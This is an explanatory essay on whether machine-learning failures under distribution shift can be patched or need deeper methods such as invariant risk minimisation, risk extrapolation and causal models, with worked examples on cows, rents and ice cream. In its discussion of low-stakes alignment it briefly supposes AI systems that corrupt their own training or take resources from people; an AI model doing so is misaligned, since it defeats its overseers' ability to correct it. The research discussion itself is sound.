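# Can failures under distribution shift be patched, or do they need deeper methods?

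## What a patch is and what a deeper method is

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. It is one of the main reasons models that do well in testing do badly afterwards. Engineers can patch each failure as it appears, or they can decide that training optimizes for the wrong thing and change that. Researchers disagree about how much patching can achieve.

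*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Suppose a neural network is trained to tell the two animals apart using labeled photographs, in which most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to distinguish green landscapes from beige ones, which was enough to classify nearly all the training pictures correctly.

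This is a thought experiment, but Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) had already documented a real case in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They ran photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". They then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest got 19% of the animals wrong in new pictures from those sites, and 41% wrong at nine new sites in the same region with the same species. Cropping each picture down to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them rose from about 2.2 to 2.5. A cropped picture still shows some ground and the same lighting,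 so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to scenery.

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given n examples with inputs x_i and correct answers y_i, it searches for the model f that makes the average error

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

as small as possible, where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. Nothing in that sum separates an animal from the grass under it. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation: it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Here the culprit is probably climate, which influences both the landscape and the animals that people keep in it. A variable that influences both a feature and the answer in this way is a confounder, and often nobody has recorded it. The shape of the animal is different. It influences what a person writes on the label, which makes it a causal feature.

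Arjovsky and colleagues point out that engineers usually shuffle all their pictures together before training, which discards evidence that could show grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. If engineers instead keep the pictures from two countries separate, they have two environments, meaning parts of the data collected under different conditions. Perhaps 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other, while cows look the same in both.

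In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which of these rules the network learned, however many pictures are used.

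### What has shifted

Whether a repair can work depends on what has changed. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between the input X and the answer Y, P(Y|X), stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes.

*Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives a small example of covariate shift and one of concept shift. In the first, a model that predicts whether a person has a job is trained only on people aged 25 or under, then applied to the whole population. The model has not seen older people, but the relation it should have learned need not have changed. In the second, a one-bedroom flat rents for an average of $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. If the table lists the number of bedrooms but not the city, the same input has two right answers. With equal numbers of flats from both cities in the training data,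 the best single guess by squared error is about $2,060, which is off by about $1,000 in each city. Even a million more rows would not reduce that error, but a column for the city would fix it by letting the model predict a different rent for each.

Under covariate shift, the same rule is right in both the training setting and the new one, and more examples of the unfamiliar inputs should help a flexible enough model learn it. Under concept shift, no rule based on the existing inputs is right in both settings, so the engineer has to collect answers from the new setting or record the missing variable. If she can do neither, she can use only inputs whose relation to the answer stays the same, and accept a less accurate model.

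The cow on the beach can be classed as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole picture, it is covariate shift, because a person would label the photograph "cow" in any country. If the model uses only the background, it is concept shift, because a beige background used to predict a camel and on the coast it does not. Arjovsky and colleagues largely concede the first reading in the dialogue that closes their paper. They say that when people label pictures by looking at them, P(Y|X) is often stable across environments, and ERM has a good chance of success if there is enough data and the training pictures cover the range of pictures the model will see. They expect more trouble when the label comes from another source, as when a model reads an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy.

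Tables about people usually leave out something that matters, so they look more like the rent example than the cow example. *Language for Distribution Shifts* reports on 169 pairs of training and target data in which performance fell significantly, and in 80% of them the main cause was a change in P(Y|X).

### Five repairs, from shallow to deep

A patch repairs an identified failure without changing the general training principle. It should also cover failures that closely resemble the original. A deeper method changes what training optimizes for, in the hope of covering shifts that nobody listed in advance.

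The simplest patch for the beach failure is to add pictures of cows on beaches to the training data and retrain, leaving ERM unchanged. This doesn't ensure that the model will recognize cows in other unusual settings, such as on snow or in the back of a lorry.

Reweighting needs no new pictures. In its basic form, described by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, the error on each training example is multiplied by the example's probability in the target data divided by its probability in the training data. If beach cows make up 1% of the training pictures and 10% of the pictures in use, the error on each one is multiplied by ten. With exact weights, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the error in use. But the method requires knowing the proportions in use and having at least some beach cows in the training set.

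Retraining the last layer reaches slightly further into the model. A neural network's earlier layers compute features, and its last layer weighs them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this repair on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Bird and background match in two groups, of 3,498 and 1,057 images, and don't match in two much smaller ones, of 184 and 56. After standard training, accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%, but the same network reached 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. It had learned to recognise birds well but gave the background too much weight. The repair keeps the earlier layers and retrains the last one on a small set of images in which bird and background are unrelated.

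That result suggests that ERM may go wrong only in the last layer. Retraining that layer is still a patch, because someone must know which correlation is spurious and find data that breaks it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and concluded that it has the potential to raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

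Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, changes the training objective to penalise unstable features. It adds a penalty to the average error when the best final rule differs from one training environment to another. Any cue whose link with the answer varies between the environments, such as grass, should lose its influence, even if the engineer never names or notices it.

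The method furthest from a patch uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An engineer who has one can restrict the model to the direct causes of the answer, and the model should then still work under any shift that leaves those causes working as before. But somebody must know the graph or discover it from data. That is feasible for a table with columns for age and income, but it makes little sense for a photograph because, as Arjovsky and colleagues remark, causation presumably runs between things in the world, not between pixels.

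Some methods do not fit this scale neatly. Just Train Twice, a method Liu and colleagues describe, trains a first model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second. This is reweighting, but nobody has identified the failure beforehand. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the error on the worst distribution in some set rather than on the training data. The objective is new, but the engineer has to guess at the shifts when choosing the set. Architecture can also block a whole family of failures without any change to the objective. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, whose design makes position hard to use, could not have taken the shortcut with the stars and moons.

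Even IRM requires some foresight. If cows stood on grass in 85% of the pictures from both countries, the penalty would have no difference to detect. A patch and a deeper method therefore differ only in how much the engineer must know about the coming shift.

### Broader data, and who expects what to work

A third approach, which fits neither definition, is to collect pictures of everything from everywhere, instead of just adding cows on beaches, so that no background predicts any animal very well. This targets no particular failure, and the training principle is still ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues accept in their closing dialogue that it can succeed. If the model can represent a rule that makes no errors in any environment, then driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to look for that rule, though it would take data from a great many environments.

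Researchers who expect scale and broad data to suffice often also argue that, as the data grow more varied, a model that captures how things actually work will predict them better than one that relies on many local regularities. But Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude, because large datasets have systematic biases too. Training sets have grown a great deal since then, so this claim needs testing against later models. *Language for Distribution Shifts* takes a middle position. It holds that scaling up works well against many real shifts, but that the relevant data can be expensive in fields such as medicine, and that it matters which data are added, not just how much.

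Advocates of causal learning, including Arjovsky and colleagues, think that the training objective is the main cause of the failures and that stable relations are worth some loss of accuracy on familiar data. Other researchers find ERM very hard to beat. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the conventional wisdom about causal features with recent experiments in which ERM rivals or outperforms methods built for unfamiliar data, and models do better on such data when they use all the available inputs, including the non-causal ones. The paper attributes this to hidden confounding. The rent example shows how that might work. The price of a cup of coffee does not cause the rent of a flat, but it is a fair clue to the city, so a model that discarded it for being non-causal would do worse.

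Others accept endless repair, provided that no small number of decisions matters much. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers systems that meet this condition. When the inputs change, such a system does badly for a while, its operators retrain it on the new data, and the total loss stays small. His target for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, is on the order of ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most loss a single decision can cause, and k is the delay before retraining catches up. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system runs. The underlying proof covers only convex (bowl-shaped) error functions, which neural networks do not have, so for neural networks Christiano relies on informal argument. He also assumes that the operators can score decisions correctly. The condition is still useful for judging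 when retraining is enough. A biologist can tolerate a mislabeled bobcat until the next round of training, but a single bad decision by a driverless car may kill someone.

These positions imply different results when a repair is tested on a shift it was not designed for. If the repair was to add photos of cows on beaches to the training data, testing the model on another beach shows very little, and testing it on cows in snow would show more. If the patched model fails on snow while a model trained with an invariance penalty does well, the case for deeper methods is stronger. Most of that support disappears if an ordinary model trained on much broader data also does well.

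Such tests are easy to spoil by indirectly giving a method information about the coming shift. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that the leading methods for raising worst-group accuracy are all tuned on validation data rich in the minority groups. A good score is then weak evidence of how a method would handle shifts that nobody anticipated.

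## The argument that some failures cannot be patched

In 2022, a group of AI safety researchers argued that no amount of extra data would fix some failures as long as engineers kept training by ERM. Their argument concerned large networks, such as language models, that engineers train on a huge fixed dataset and then put to other uses. First, if something that influences the answer is missing from the data, the relation between input and answer differs from place to place, and no single rule fitted to the pooled data is right everywhere. Second, engineers train a model to predict and then let it make decisions, which can break the relations it learned. The researchers call a model causally confused if it is wrong about what causes what in the world.

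### Why pooled data can be wrong everywhere

Their example involves shorts and ice cream. A model sees whether a person is wearing shorts and predicts whether that person will buy ice cream the same day. It does not see the weather. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream with probability 0.9 on sunny days and 0.1 on dull ones. If s is the share of shorts days that are sunny, the right prediction for someone in shorts is

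0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

In town A, 90% of shorts days are sunny, so the right prediction is 0.82. In town B, the share is 50% and the right prediction is 0.50. If an engineer pools equal numbers of records from the two towns and trains a model by ERM, it predicts 0.66, which is 0.16 too low in town A and 0.16 too high in town B.

As with the rents in Manhattan and Pittsburgh, more records in the same proportions would not help. Adding records from town B, where the model will be used, helps only partly. If town B supplies nine records for every one from town A, the prediction is 0.532, which is still too high for B and is now badly wrong for A. The prediction falls to 0.50 only as A's share of the data shrinks to zero. Varied training data therefore does not solve the problem in this example, because the mix of sunny and dull days in training needs to match the mix in use.

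How much the error matters depends on what people do with the prediction. If the model must answer yes or no, it says yes in both towns and is right 82% of the time in A and 50% in B. Nobody who sees only the shorts could do better. The error does matter in a town C where only 26% of shorts days are sunny, because the pooled model still says yes and is wrong 74% of the time.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), which proposes a rival to IRM, makes the same point more generally in a remark. Even if the training data cover every possible intervention on the inputs, ERM does not in general recover the mechanism that produces the answer, because its solution depends on how much of the data comes from each environment. In the paper's example, handwritten digits are coloured so that colour predicts the answer better than shape does. If all but a vanishingly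 small fraction of the data looks like this, ERM learns to use colour, whatever the rest contains.

The case that Arjovsky and colleagues allow for ERM with very broad data requires a rule that makes no errors in any environment. The argument's proponents must therefore assume that no such rule is available to large models trained on text and images. This is plausible for a language model, since the writer of a text knew things that the text does not reveal, and nobody could predict each next word with certainty.

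One obvious repair is to add a column for the town, which lets the model predict 0.82 in A and 0.50 in B, as a column for the city did for the rents. This doesn't help in town C until someone collects records there. Adding a column for the weather is better, because the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 hold in all three towns. The argument allows for both repairs, which leave ERM unchanged, but both require someone to know what is missing.

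A deeper method does not supply the missing weather either. In a similar example in the risk extrapolation paper, where the same input calls for different predictions in different environments, both IRM and the paper's own method would push the prediction toward 0.5, which means no longer using that input to predict. For the shorts, 0.5 is closer to the truth than 0.66 in towns B and C but further from it in A. Losing some accuracy in A is reasonable in exchange for protection against a town like C.

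Critics replied that a neural network might infer the weather from other data. If the records also show who bought sunscreen, the network can form an internal estimate of something like sunshine that accounts for the sunscreen, the shorts and the ice cream together. The proponents answered that a model trained on fixed data can estimate such a variable, but that the estimate can't be confirmed without environment labels or data from interventions. This objection seems too strong when applied to prediction, because a good summary of the available clues improves the prediction whether or not it is the true cause.

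Another critic asked what the hidden variable would be for a language model, and suggested the web address a text came from or, for computer code, the memory of the machine it was written for. The critic saw no reason why missing either one would do anything worse than make the model less competent. A language model usually has paragraphs of context from which to infer such variables, so the argument about prediction is weaker for it than for a table with one column.

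### When the model's own use causes the shift

The argument is stronger for models that make decisions. Suppose it is sunny in town A on 60% of days, and people there wear shorts on 60% of sunny days and 10% of dull ones, which gives the 90% figure used above. Suppose also that wearing shorts doesn't affect anyone's appetite for ice cream. Then people buy ice cream on 82% of the days when they wear shorts and 42% of the days when they don't. A model with a column for the town learns both figures correctly.

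An ice cream seller in town A looks at these figures and gives away shorts, expecting to raise sales from 42% to 82% among people who would otherwise have worn trousers. Everyone in town then wears the shorts every day. Only 60% of shorts days are now sunny, so people in shorts buy ice cream on 58% of days. This was the town's average before the giveaway, so the giveaway has not raised sales.

The model's predictions were correct as predictions, but the seller used them to answer a different question, about what happens when someone makes people wear shorts. Statisticians write the probability of Y when someone makes X happen as P(Y | do(X)), to distinguish it from P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to occur. In town A, the first is 0.58 and the second is 0.82. Adding a column for the town doesn't bring the model's estimate closer to 0.58, because the effects of shorts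 and sunshine are mixed together even within a single town. The risk extrapolation paper makes the same distinction, saying that non-causal relations can sometimes be useful for prediction, but that choosing an intervention requires a truly causal model.

The giveaway also lowered P(Y|X) for people in shorts from 0.82 to 0.58. This is a concept shift, and the seller caused it by acting on the model. Similarly, if a model rates a loan applicant as likely to default and the bank responds by charging a high interest rate, the rate itself makes default more likely. A language model can also change its own inputs. In training, every word came from a human writer who often knew more than the text shows. If the model makes a mistake early in a passage it writes, it continues as though a knowledgeable person had written the mistake, which leads to more errors.

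So the proponents expect the shift to be hard to avoid, because data collected beforehand, however broad, come from a world in which the model was not yet acting.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

Formal results on learning for an unseen setting give the argument some support, though less than people sometimes suppose. The usual starting point is a bound by Ben-David and collaborators, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) breaks into three terms. Roughly, with the exact constants left out,

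error in the new setting ≤ error in the training setting + difference between the two sets of inputs + error of the best shared rule.

The last term is the error of the single rule that does best across both settings together. For towns A and C it is large, and collecting more records from A does not reduce it. An engineer cannot estimate it without some answers from the new setting. The full expression is an upper limit on the error, so a large last term means that a model could fail, not that it will.

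The simplest proof of impossibility concerns inputs of a kind that never occurred in training. Suppose they make up 30% of the inputs in use, and the correct answer is always yes or no. Imagine two worlds with the same training data but opposite correct answers for that 30%. An algorithm that uses only the training data produces the same model in both worlds, so each answer the model gives on the unfamiliar inputs is right in one world and wrong in the other. In at least one world, it is therefore wrong on at least 15% of all inputs. Some methods make the familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike to the model, but this cannot supply the missing answers.

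Ben-David and Urner proved in 2012 that guarantees can fail even under much more favorable conditions, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) recounts. In their setting, the same rule gives the right answers in training and in use, and every region of the inputs is at least half as likely in training as in use. The class of rules the learner chooses from includes one that makes no errors in the new setting, and no rule in the class can be used to distinguish the training inputs from the new ones. Even so, no algorithm can learn reliably from samples below a certain size, and that size cannot be bounded using only the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility.

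This last result concerns covariate shift, where more data does eventually work. It shows that the amount needed may be impractical, which is weaker than showing that patching must fail. The proofs also apply to every algorithm, including IRM and other methods that change the training objective. A deeper method escapes them only by assuming something about the new setting, such as that the mechanism behind the answer stays the same. *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (Krueger, 2021) makes the general point that nobody can guarantee good out-of-distribution performance without assumptions about the out-of-distribution data. The proofs therefore favour deeper methods only to the extent that those methods' assumptions are more believable than the assumption behind broader data, which is that the new setting will resemble something already collected.

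### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes with many distribution shifts must have learned what causes what.

The seller in town A can illustrate how the proof works. Each morning she stocks either ice cream or soup. Every customer wants one or the other, and she earns the same on each. She is told in advance how conditions will change but can't practise under the new ones. An outsider who knows nothing about the town asks what she would stock under various changes, including mixtures of changes. In one mixture, something makes the customer want soup whatever the weather with probability r, and otherwise something makes the day sunny. The customer then wants ice cream with probability 0.9(1 − r), so ice cream is the better choice if this is greater than 0.5, which happens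 when r is below 4/9. If the outsider finds that her answer changes at 4/9, he can divide 0.5 by 5/9 to get 0.9, the probability that a customer wants ice cream when someone has made the day sunny.

He then replaces the sunny day with a day on which everyone is made to wear shorts. If the seller understands the town, her answer flips at r = 0.14, since 0.58 × 0.86 is about 0.5. It flips at the same point if everyone is made to wear trousers, so the outsider learns that clothing makes no difference. A causally confused seller who relied on the figure of 0.82 would keep stocking ice cream in the shorts case up to r = 0.39, and would lose money between 0.14 and 0.39. Her mistake about causes leads to bad decisions under some shift, so an agent that makes no bad decisions under any shift cannot be making that kind of mistake.

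The theorem generalises this. Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which fix a variable, shift it by a constant or otherwise replace its values without reference to other variables. They show that for almost all decision problems meeting their assumptions, the best decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the full causal graph of everything that influences the payoff, along with its probabilities. If an imperfect agent's regret, the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible, is at most δ under every such shift, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. This model may miss some weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions. In simulations, they recovered causal models from agents'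 decisions.

Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. Some shift must change which decision is best, since otherwise one fixed rule would be enough. And the agent's decision must not influence the part of the environment that determines the payoff. This second assumption holds for choosing what to stock, but it would fail for giving away shorts to sell ice cream if shorts had any effect on sales. So the theorem as proved excludes the case where the causal confusion argument is strongest. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title suggests that someone has since extended the result.

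This result applies to agents that are robust to changes in every variable of their environment, including hidden ones. Few real systems need to be nearly that robust, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to reveal only part of the causal model. They also count an agent as having learned a causal model if the model can be reconstructed from the agent's decisions. A system that an engineer somehow patched for every possible shift, one at a time, would therefore count too. The theorem doesn't distinguish between patches and deeper methods, but it implies that a fully robust system contains as much information as a causal model, however it was built.

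The argument also does not establish which kind of training would produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt write that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn causes but does not make a simple reward signal sufficient, because the data may not determine the causal model. An engineer who knows only how often X and Y occur together usually cannot tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and more data of the same kind will not help.

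*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes the stronger claim, presented as a theorem, that any algorithm with out-of-distribution guarantees must implicitly encode causal structure. Fokoué concludes that systems trained only on observational data, including virtually all current language models, can learn only associations. His proof assumes that the mechanism producing the answer is identical in every environment, and it treats any feature with a stable relation to the answer as causal. The conclusion that only causal features are safe therefore comes close to restating the premises. That conclusion also offers little help in the shorts example, where the relevant cause is missing from the data.

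### Learning causes from text

Fokoué's conclusion about language models is open to an objection that a critic had already raised against the causal confusion argument in 2022. Text contains explanations and reports of experiments as well as bare correlations. A language model is trained on statements that the moon causes tides and that tiny organisms cause mould, along with many warnings that correlation is not causation. People also learn most of their science from books and papers rather than from their own experiments.

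The proponents accepted that models would learn to imitate how people discuss causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning. But they doubted that the reasoning would be robust, and asked whether a model that can state a causal fact also uses it when the question is asked in another form. The critic pointed out that GPT-3, then a leading language model, had done well on mathematical word problems. The proponents replied that a model can do well on one collection of problems without doing mathematics robustly. That exchange is now four years old, and doubts about GPT-3's arithmetic are weak evidence about current models.

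The critic is probably right about shorts and ice cream. Anyone who has read a little about weather knows why the two go together, and a language model could learn this too. Reading helps much less with correlations nobody has written about, such as a quirk in how one hospital labels its scans.

A related objection is that as models grow and compress their data better, they should keep the causal account and drop the shortcuts. A model that stores the fact that sunshine leads to shorts, sunscreen and ice cream doesn't need separate links between each pair. The proponents called this kind of reasoning speculative but did not dismiss it. They had a small piece of evidence for their own view from DALL-E 2, an image generator of the time. When they asked it for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, eight of its ten pictures showed a red sign. Krueger also cites a systematic evaluation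 in which a wide range of deep learning methods failed to reliably predict the underlying factors behind unfamiliar data, even though their training included the correct values of those factors.

Richens and Everitt cite a more encouraging case, in which a small language model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. Ordinary training can therefore produce something much like a causal model. But the list of moves determines the position of every piece, so this case has no equivalent of the unrecorded weather.

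When a cause really is missing, good compression gives a model no reason to drop the shortcut. A person in town A who knows all about sunshine but cannot see outside should still predict 0.82 on hearing that someone is wearing shorts. They should predict 0.58 if everyone had been given shorts. The model needs to distinguish these two cases, but its prediction score on ordinary days in town A does not measure whether it does.

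### Whether further training can undo the confusion

The proponents argue that further ERM on new data may teach a model the new correlations without teaching it causes. They were answering a reader who suggested that a model could simply learn from its mistakes. For example, retraining the seller's model after a season of free shorts gives it the figure of 0.58 for people in shorts, which is right while the giveaway lasts. When the giveaway ends, shorts again indicate sunny days, so the model is wrong again.

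Christiano has a stronger answer than this suggests, because his case for continual retraining in *Low stakes alignment* assumes that the system sometimes acts at random to explore. If the seller gives everyone shorts on randomly chosen days and records which days those were, the data will show no difference in sales. A model trained on that data by ERM then learns that the giveaway doesn't affect sales. A month of random giveaways is cheap, and it corrects the model's mistake without any change to the training objective.

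But it works only if the seller can tolerate the mistakes. Christiano's low-stakes condition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. He assumes low stakes to isolate one part of a larger problem, and leaves catastrophes to be handled separately. He adds that a low-stakes setting can still be unsafe, because things can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that humans do not understand. Operators may also have to wait years to find out whether a decision was good.

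Proponents of the causal confusion argument largely agree that continual retraining may well be enough when a model only predicts. They worry about a model that moves from fixed training data to acting in the world, where its own actions may cause a shift so fast that the harm is done before anyone can retrain it. The two positions differ mostly over how many uses of AI meet Christiano's condition.

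When an early mistake would do too much harm, engineers have to correct the model before they deploy it, usually by fine-tuning. The proponents said their argument depends on four questions. The first three are whether the training data contain spurious correlations, whether large-scale training picks them up, and whether deployment changes things too suddenly for retraining to keep pace. They thought the answer to all three was probably yes. The fourth, which they called the most important and the most uncertain, is whether fine-tuning can correct or override spurious correlations a model has already learned.

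One reader replied with the last-layer result on Waterbirds, which gives some reason for optimism, but in that case the network had already learned the right feature. It is less clear what fine-tuning can do when the model has never learned it, or when nobody knows which correlation to break. Even a successful repair could be expensive if it takes a lot of human feedback.

Good scores after fine-tuning would not show whether patching is enough, because a model can match or beat people on familiar data while relying on concepts very different from theirs. Krueger points out that this is not a drawback if one cares only about performance, but it becomes a problem when people need to predict how the system will behave in a situation that they did not foresee and the training data did not cover. Later experiments on language models directly test how well fine-tuning removes a model's reliance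 on a false cue.

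## Invariant risk minimisation and what has been proved about it

The main attempt to change the training objective grew out of a statistical method for finding causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the familiar fact that a rule that predicts an answer from all of its direct causes keeps working when anything else in the system changes. The method therefore searches for variables whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment, and treats them as candidate causes.

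Their method, invariant causal prediction, fits a linear regression on every subset of the measured variables, including the empty one. For each subset, the statistician tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every environment. She keeps the subsets that pass and reports only the variables that appear in all of them. If nobody has interfered with the answer itself and no hidden variable influences both the answer and its causes, the set of true direct causes will pass, except at a small error rate that she sets in advance. Whenever that set passes, every variable she reports is a direct cause. She doesn't need to know what differed between the environments.

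Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the altered cells than in the undisturbed ones, so the empty subset failed. After they accounted for a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only YPL273W passed.

The method is cautious. If the environments are all alike, many subsets pass, and if those subsets have no variable in common, the statistician reports no causes. This suits a biologist who wants to avoid false discoveries, but it is less useful to an engineer whose model has to give an answer for every picture.

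It also doesn't carry over to images. A grey image of only 14 by 14 pixels has 196 variables and about 10^59 subsets. A faster search would not help much, because the same pixel shows a cow's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so no subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label "cow". Any stable features have to be computed from the pixels, as a neural network's earlier layers do.

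### From a search to a training objective

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore split the model into two parts. One part, Φ, turns the input into features, and the other, w, turns the features into an answer. Writing R_e for the average error in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the problem

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other final rule on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

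The problem has two levels because the condition contains its own minimisation. With squared error, the condition means that the average answer for a given value of the features must be the same in every environment. Greenness fails this test if the share of cows on grass differs between countries. IRM requires less than invariant causal prediction because the scatter around that average may differ between environments.

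The two-level problem is very hard to solve for a neural network, because each change to Φ requires finding the best final rule again in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues considered penalising the distance between w and each environment's best rule. But as Φ shrinks an unwanted feature towards zero, the best rule's weight on that feature grows to compensate, and the penalty jumps at the point where the feature disappears.

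Their practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and reduces w to a multiplier fixed at 1:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

If multiplying every prediction by 1.01 or 0.99 would lower the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The engineer chooses λ, the weight on the penalty, and setting λ to zero gives ERM.

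### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the method with two input variables and an answer:

- X1 is random with mean zero and variance s.
- Y is X1 plus noise of variance s.
- X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1.

The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y, like a gauge that measures Y with a small error.

Consider a rule that predicts aX1 + bX2. If the noise in X2 has variance v, the mean squared error is

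s(1 − a − b)² + s(1 − b)² + vb².

With v = 1, this is smallest at a = 1/(s + 1) and b = s/(s + 1). The best weights are therefore 1/11 and 10/11 when s is 10, and 1/21 and 20/21 when s is 20. With equal amounts of data pooled from both environments, the average s is 15, and ERM gives a weight of 1/16 to X1 and 15/16 to X2. Its average error is 15/16, or about 0.94. The invariant rule, which gives a weight of 1 to X1 and 0 to X2, has an average error of 15, which is 16 times as large.

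Reweighting the environments would barely change the pooled rule. Any mixture of the two behaves like a single environment with s between 10 and 20, so the weight on X2 stays between 0.91 and 0.95. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that minimising the error in the worst training environment also amounts to a reweighting, so it cannot produce the invariant rule either.

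For a rule f, the slope in the IRMv1 penalty is 2E[(f − Y)f]. When f is X1, the difference f − Y is just the noise in Y with its sign reversed. That noise is unrelated to X1, so the slope is zero in both environments. For the pooled rule, the slope works out as

(30/256)(15 − s),

which is 0.59 when s is 10 and −0.59 when s is 20. The pooled rule's predictions are slightly too large in one environment and slightly too small in the other. Squaring gives a penalty of 0.34 in each. If the engineer had only one environment, with s equal to 15, the pooled rule would have no penalty at all.

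Only two rules have zero penalty in both environments: the invariant rule, whose average error is 15, and the rule that always predicts zero, whose average error is 30. As λ grows without limit, the minimum of the IRMv1 objective therefore moves to the invariant rule, but slowly, because the penalty is almost flat near that rule. For example, a rule with weights of 0.983 on X1 and 0.1 on X2 has an average error of 12.3, and its penalties add up to only 0.0006. λ has to reach nearly 10,000 before the invariant rule scores better than this one.

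So far, the invariant rule has only done worse. The table gives the mean squared error of both rules under various test conditions.

| Test condition | Pooled rule | Invariant rule |
|---|---|---|
| s = 10, noise in X2 of variance 1 | 0.92 | 10 |
| s = 20, noise in X2 of variance 1 | 0.96 | 20 |
| s = 15, noise in X2 of variance 4 | 3.6 | 15 |
| s = 15, noise in X2 of variance 17 | 15 | 15 |
| s = 15, noise in X2 of variance 100 | 88 | 15 |
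| s = 0.5, noise in X2 of variance 1 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

When s is 15, the invariant rule predicts better than the pooled rule only if the variance of the noise in X2 exceeds 17, so a gauge that becomes somewhat less reliable is still worth using. If the gauge breaks and always shows a million, the pooled rule predicts about 937,500 whatever Y is, while the invariant rule works as well as before. The invariant rule is also slightly better when s falls below about 0.88, because X1 then predicts Y more accurately than the gauge.

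The invariant rule thus protects against large shifts but is less accurate when the shift is small. If s is 15 and a broken gauge has noise of variance 100, the invariant rule has the lower average error only if the gauge is broken more than 16% of the time. If the noise has variance 10,000, this threshold drops to 0.16%. Someone who cares more about the worst case than the average would choose the invariant rule at a lower breakage rate. The rule gives no protection if the relation between X1 and Y changes.

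### Equalising the errors instead

The main variant of IRM compares the sizes of the errors in different environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assumes that future shifts will resemble the differences between the training environments but may be larger. Its minimax version minimises the largest weighted sum of the environments' errors, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. With two environments and weights no lower than −1, the quantity to minimise is twice the larger error minus the smaller one. If the errors are 0.10 and 0.20, this gives 0.30, the error to expect after a further shift of the same size in the same direction.

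The version that engineers use in practice adds a penalty on the variance of the errors. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) writes it as

Σ_e R_e + λ · Var(R_1, …, R_m),

and reports that the inventors of the method found this form smoother to optimise. The penalty can push the error up in the environment where the model does best. This may be worthwhile if the model does well there only because it uses a shortcut.

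Risk extrapolation has a clear advantage over IRM under covariate shift. The risk extrapolation paper points out that every rule is then already invariant in the sense IRM requires, so IRM offers nothing beyond ERM. Risk extrapolation's penalty on unequal errors can still help by making a small model use more of its capacity on rare inputs. The paper also proves that equal errors can be enough to identify causal structure under suitable conditions.

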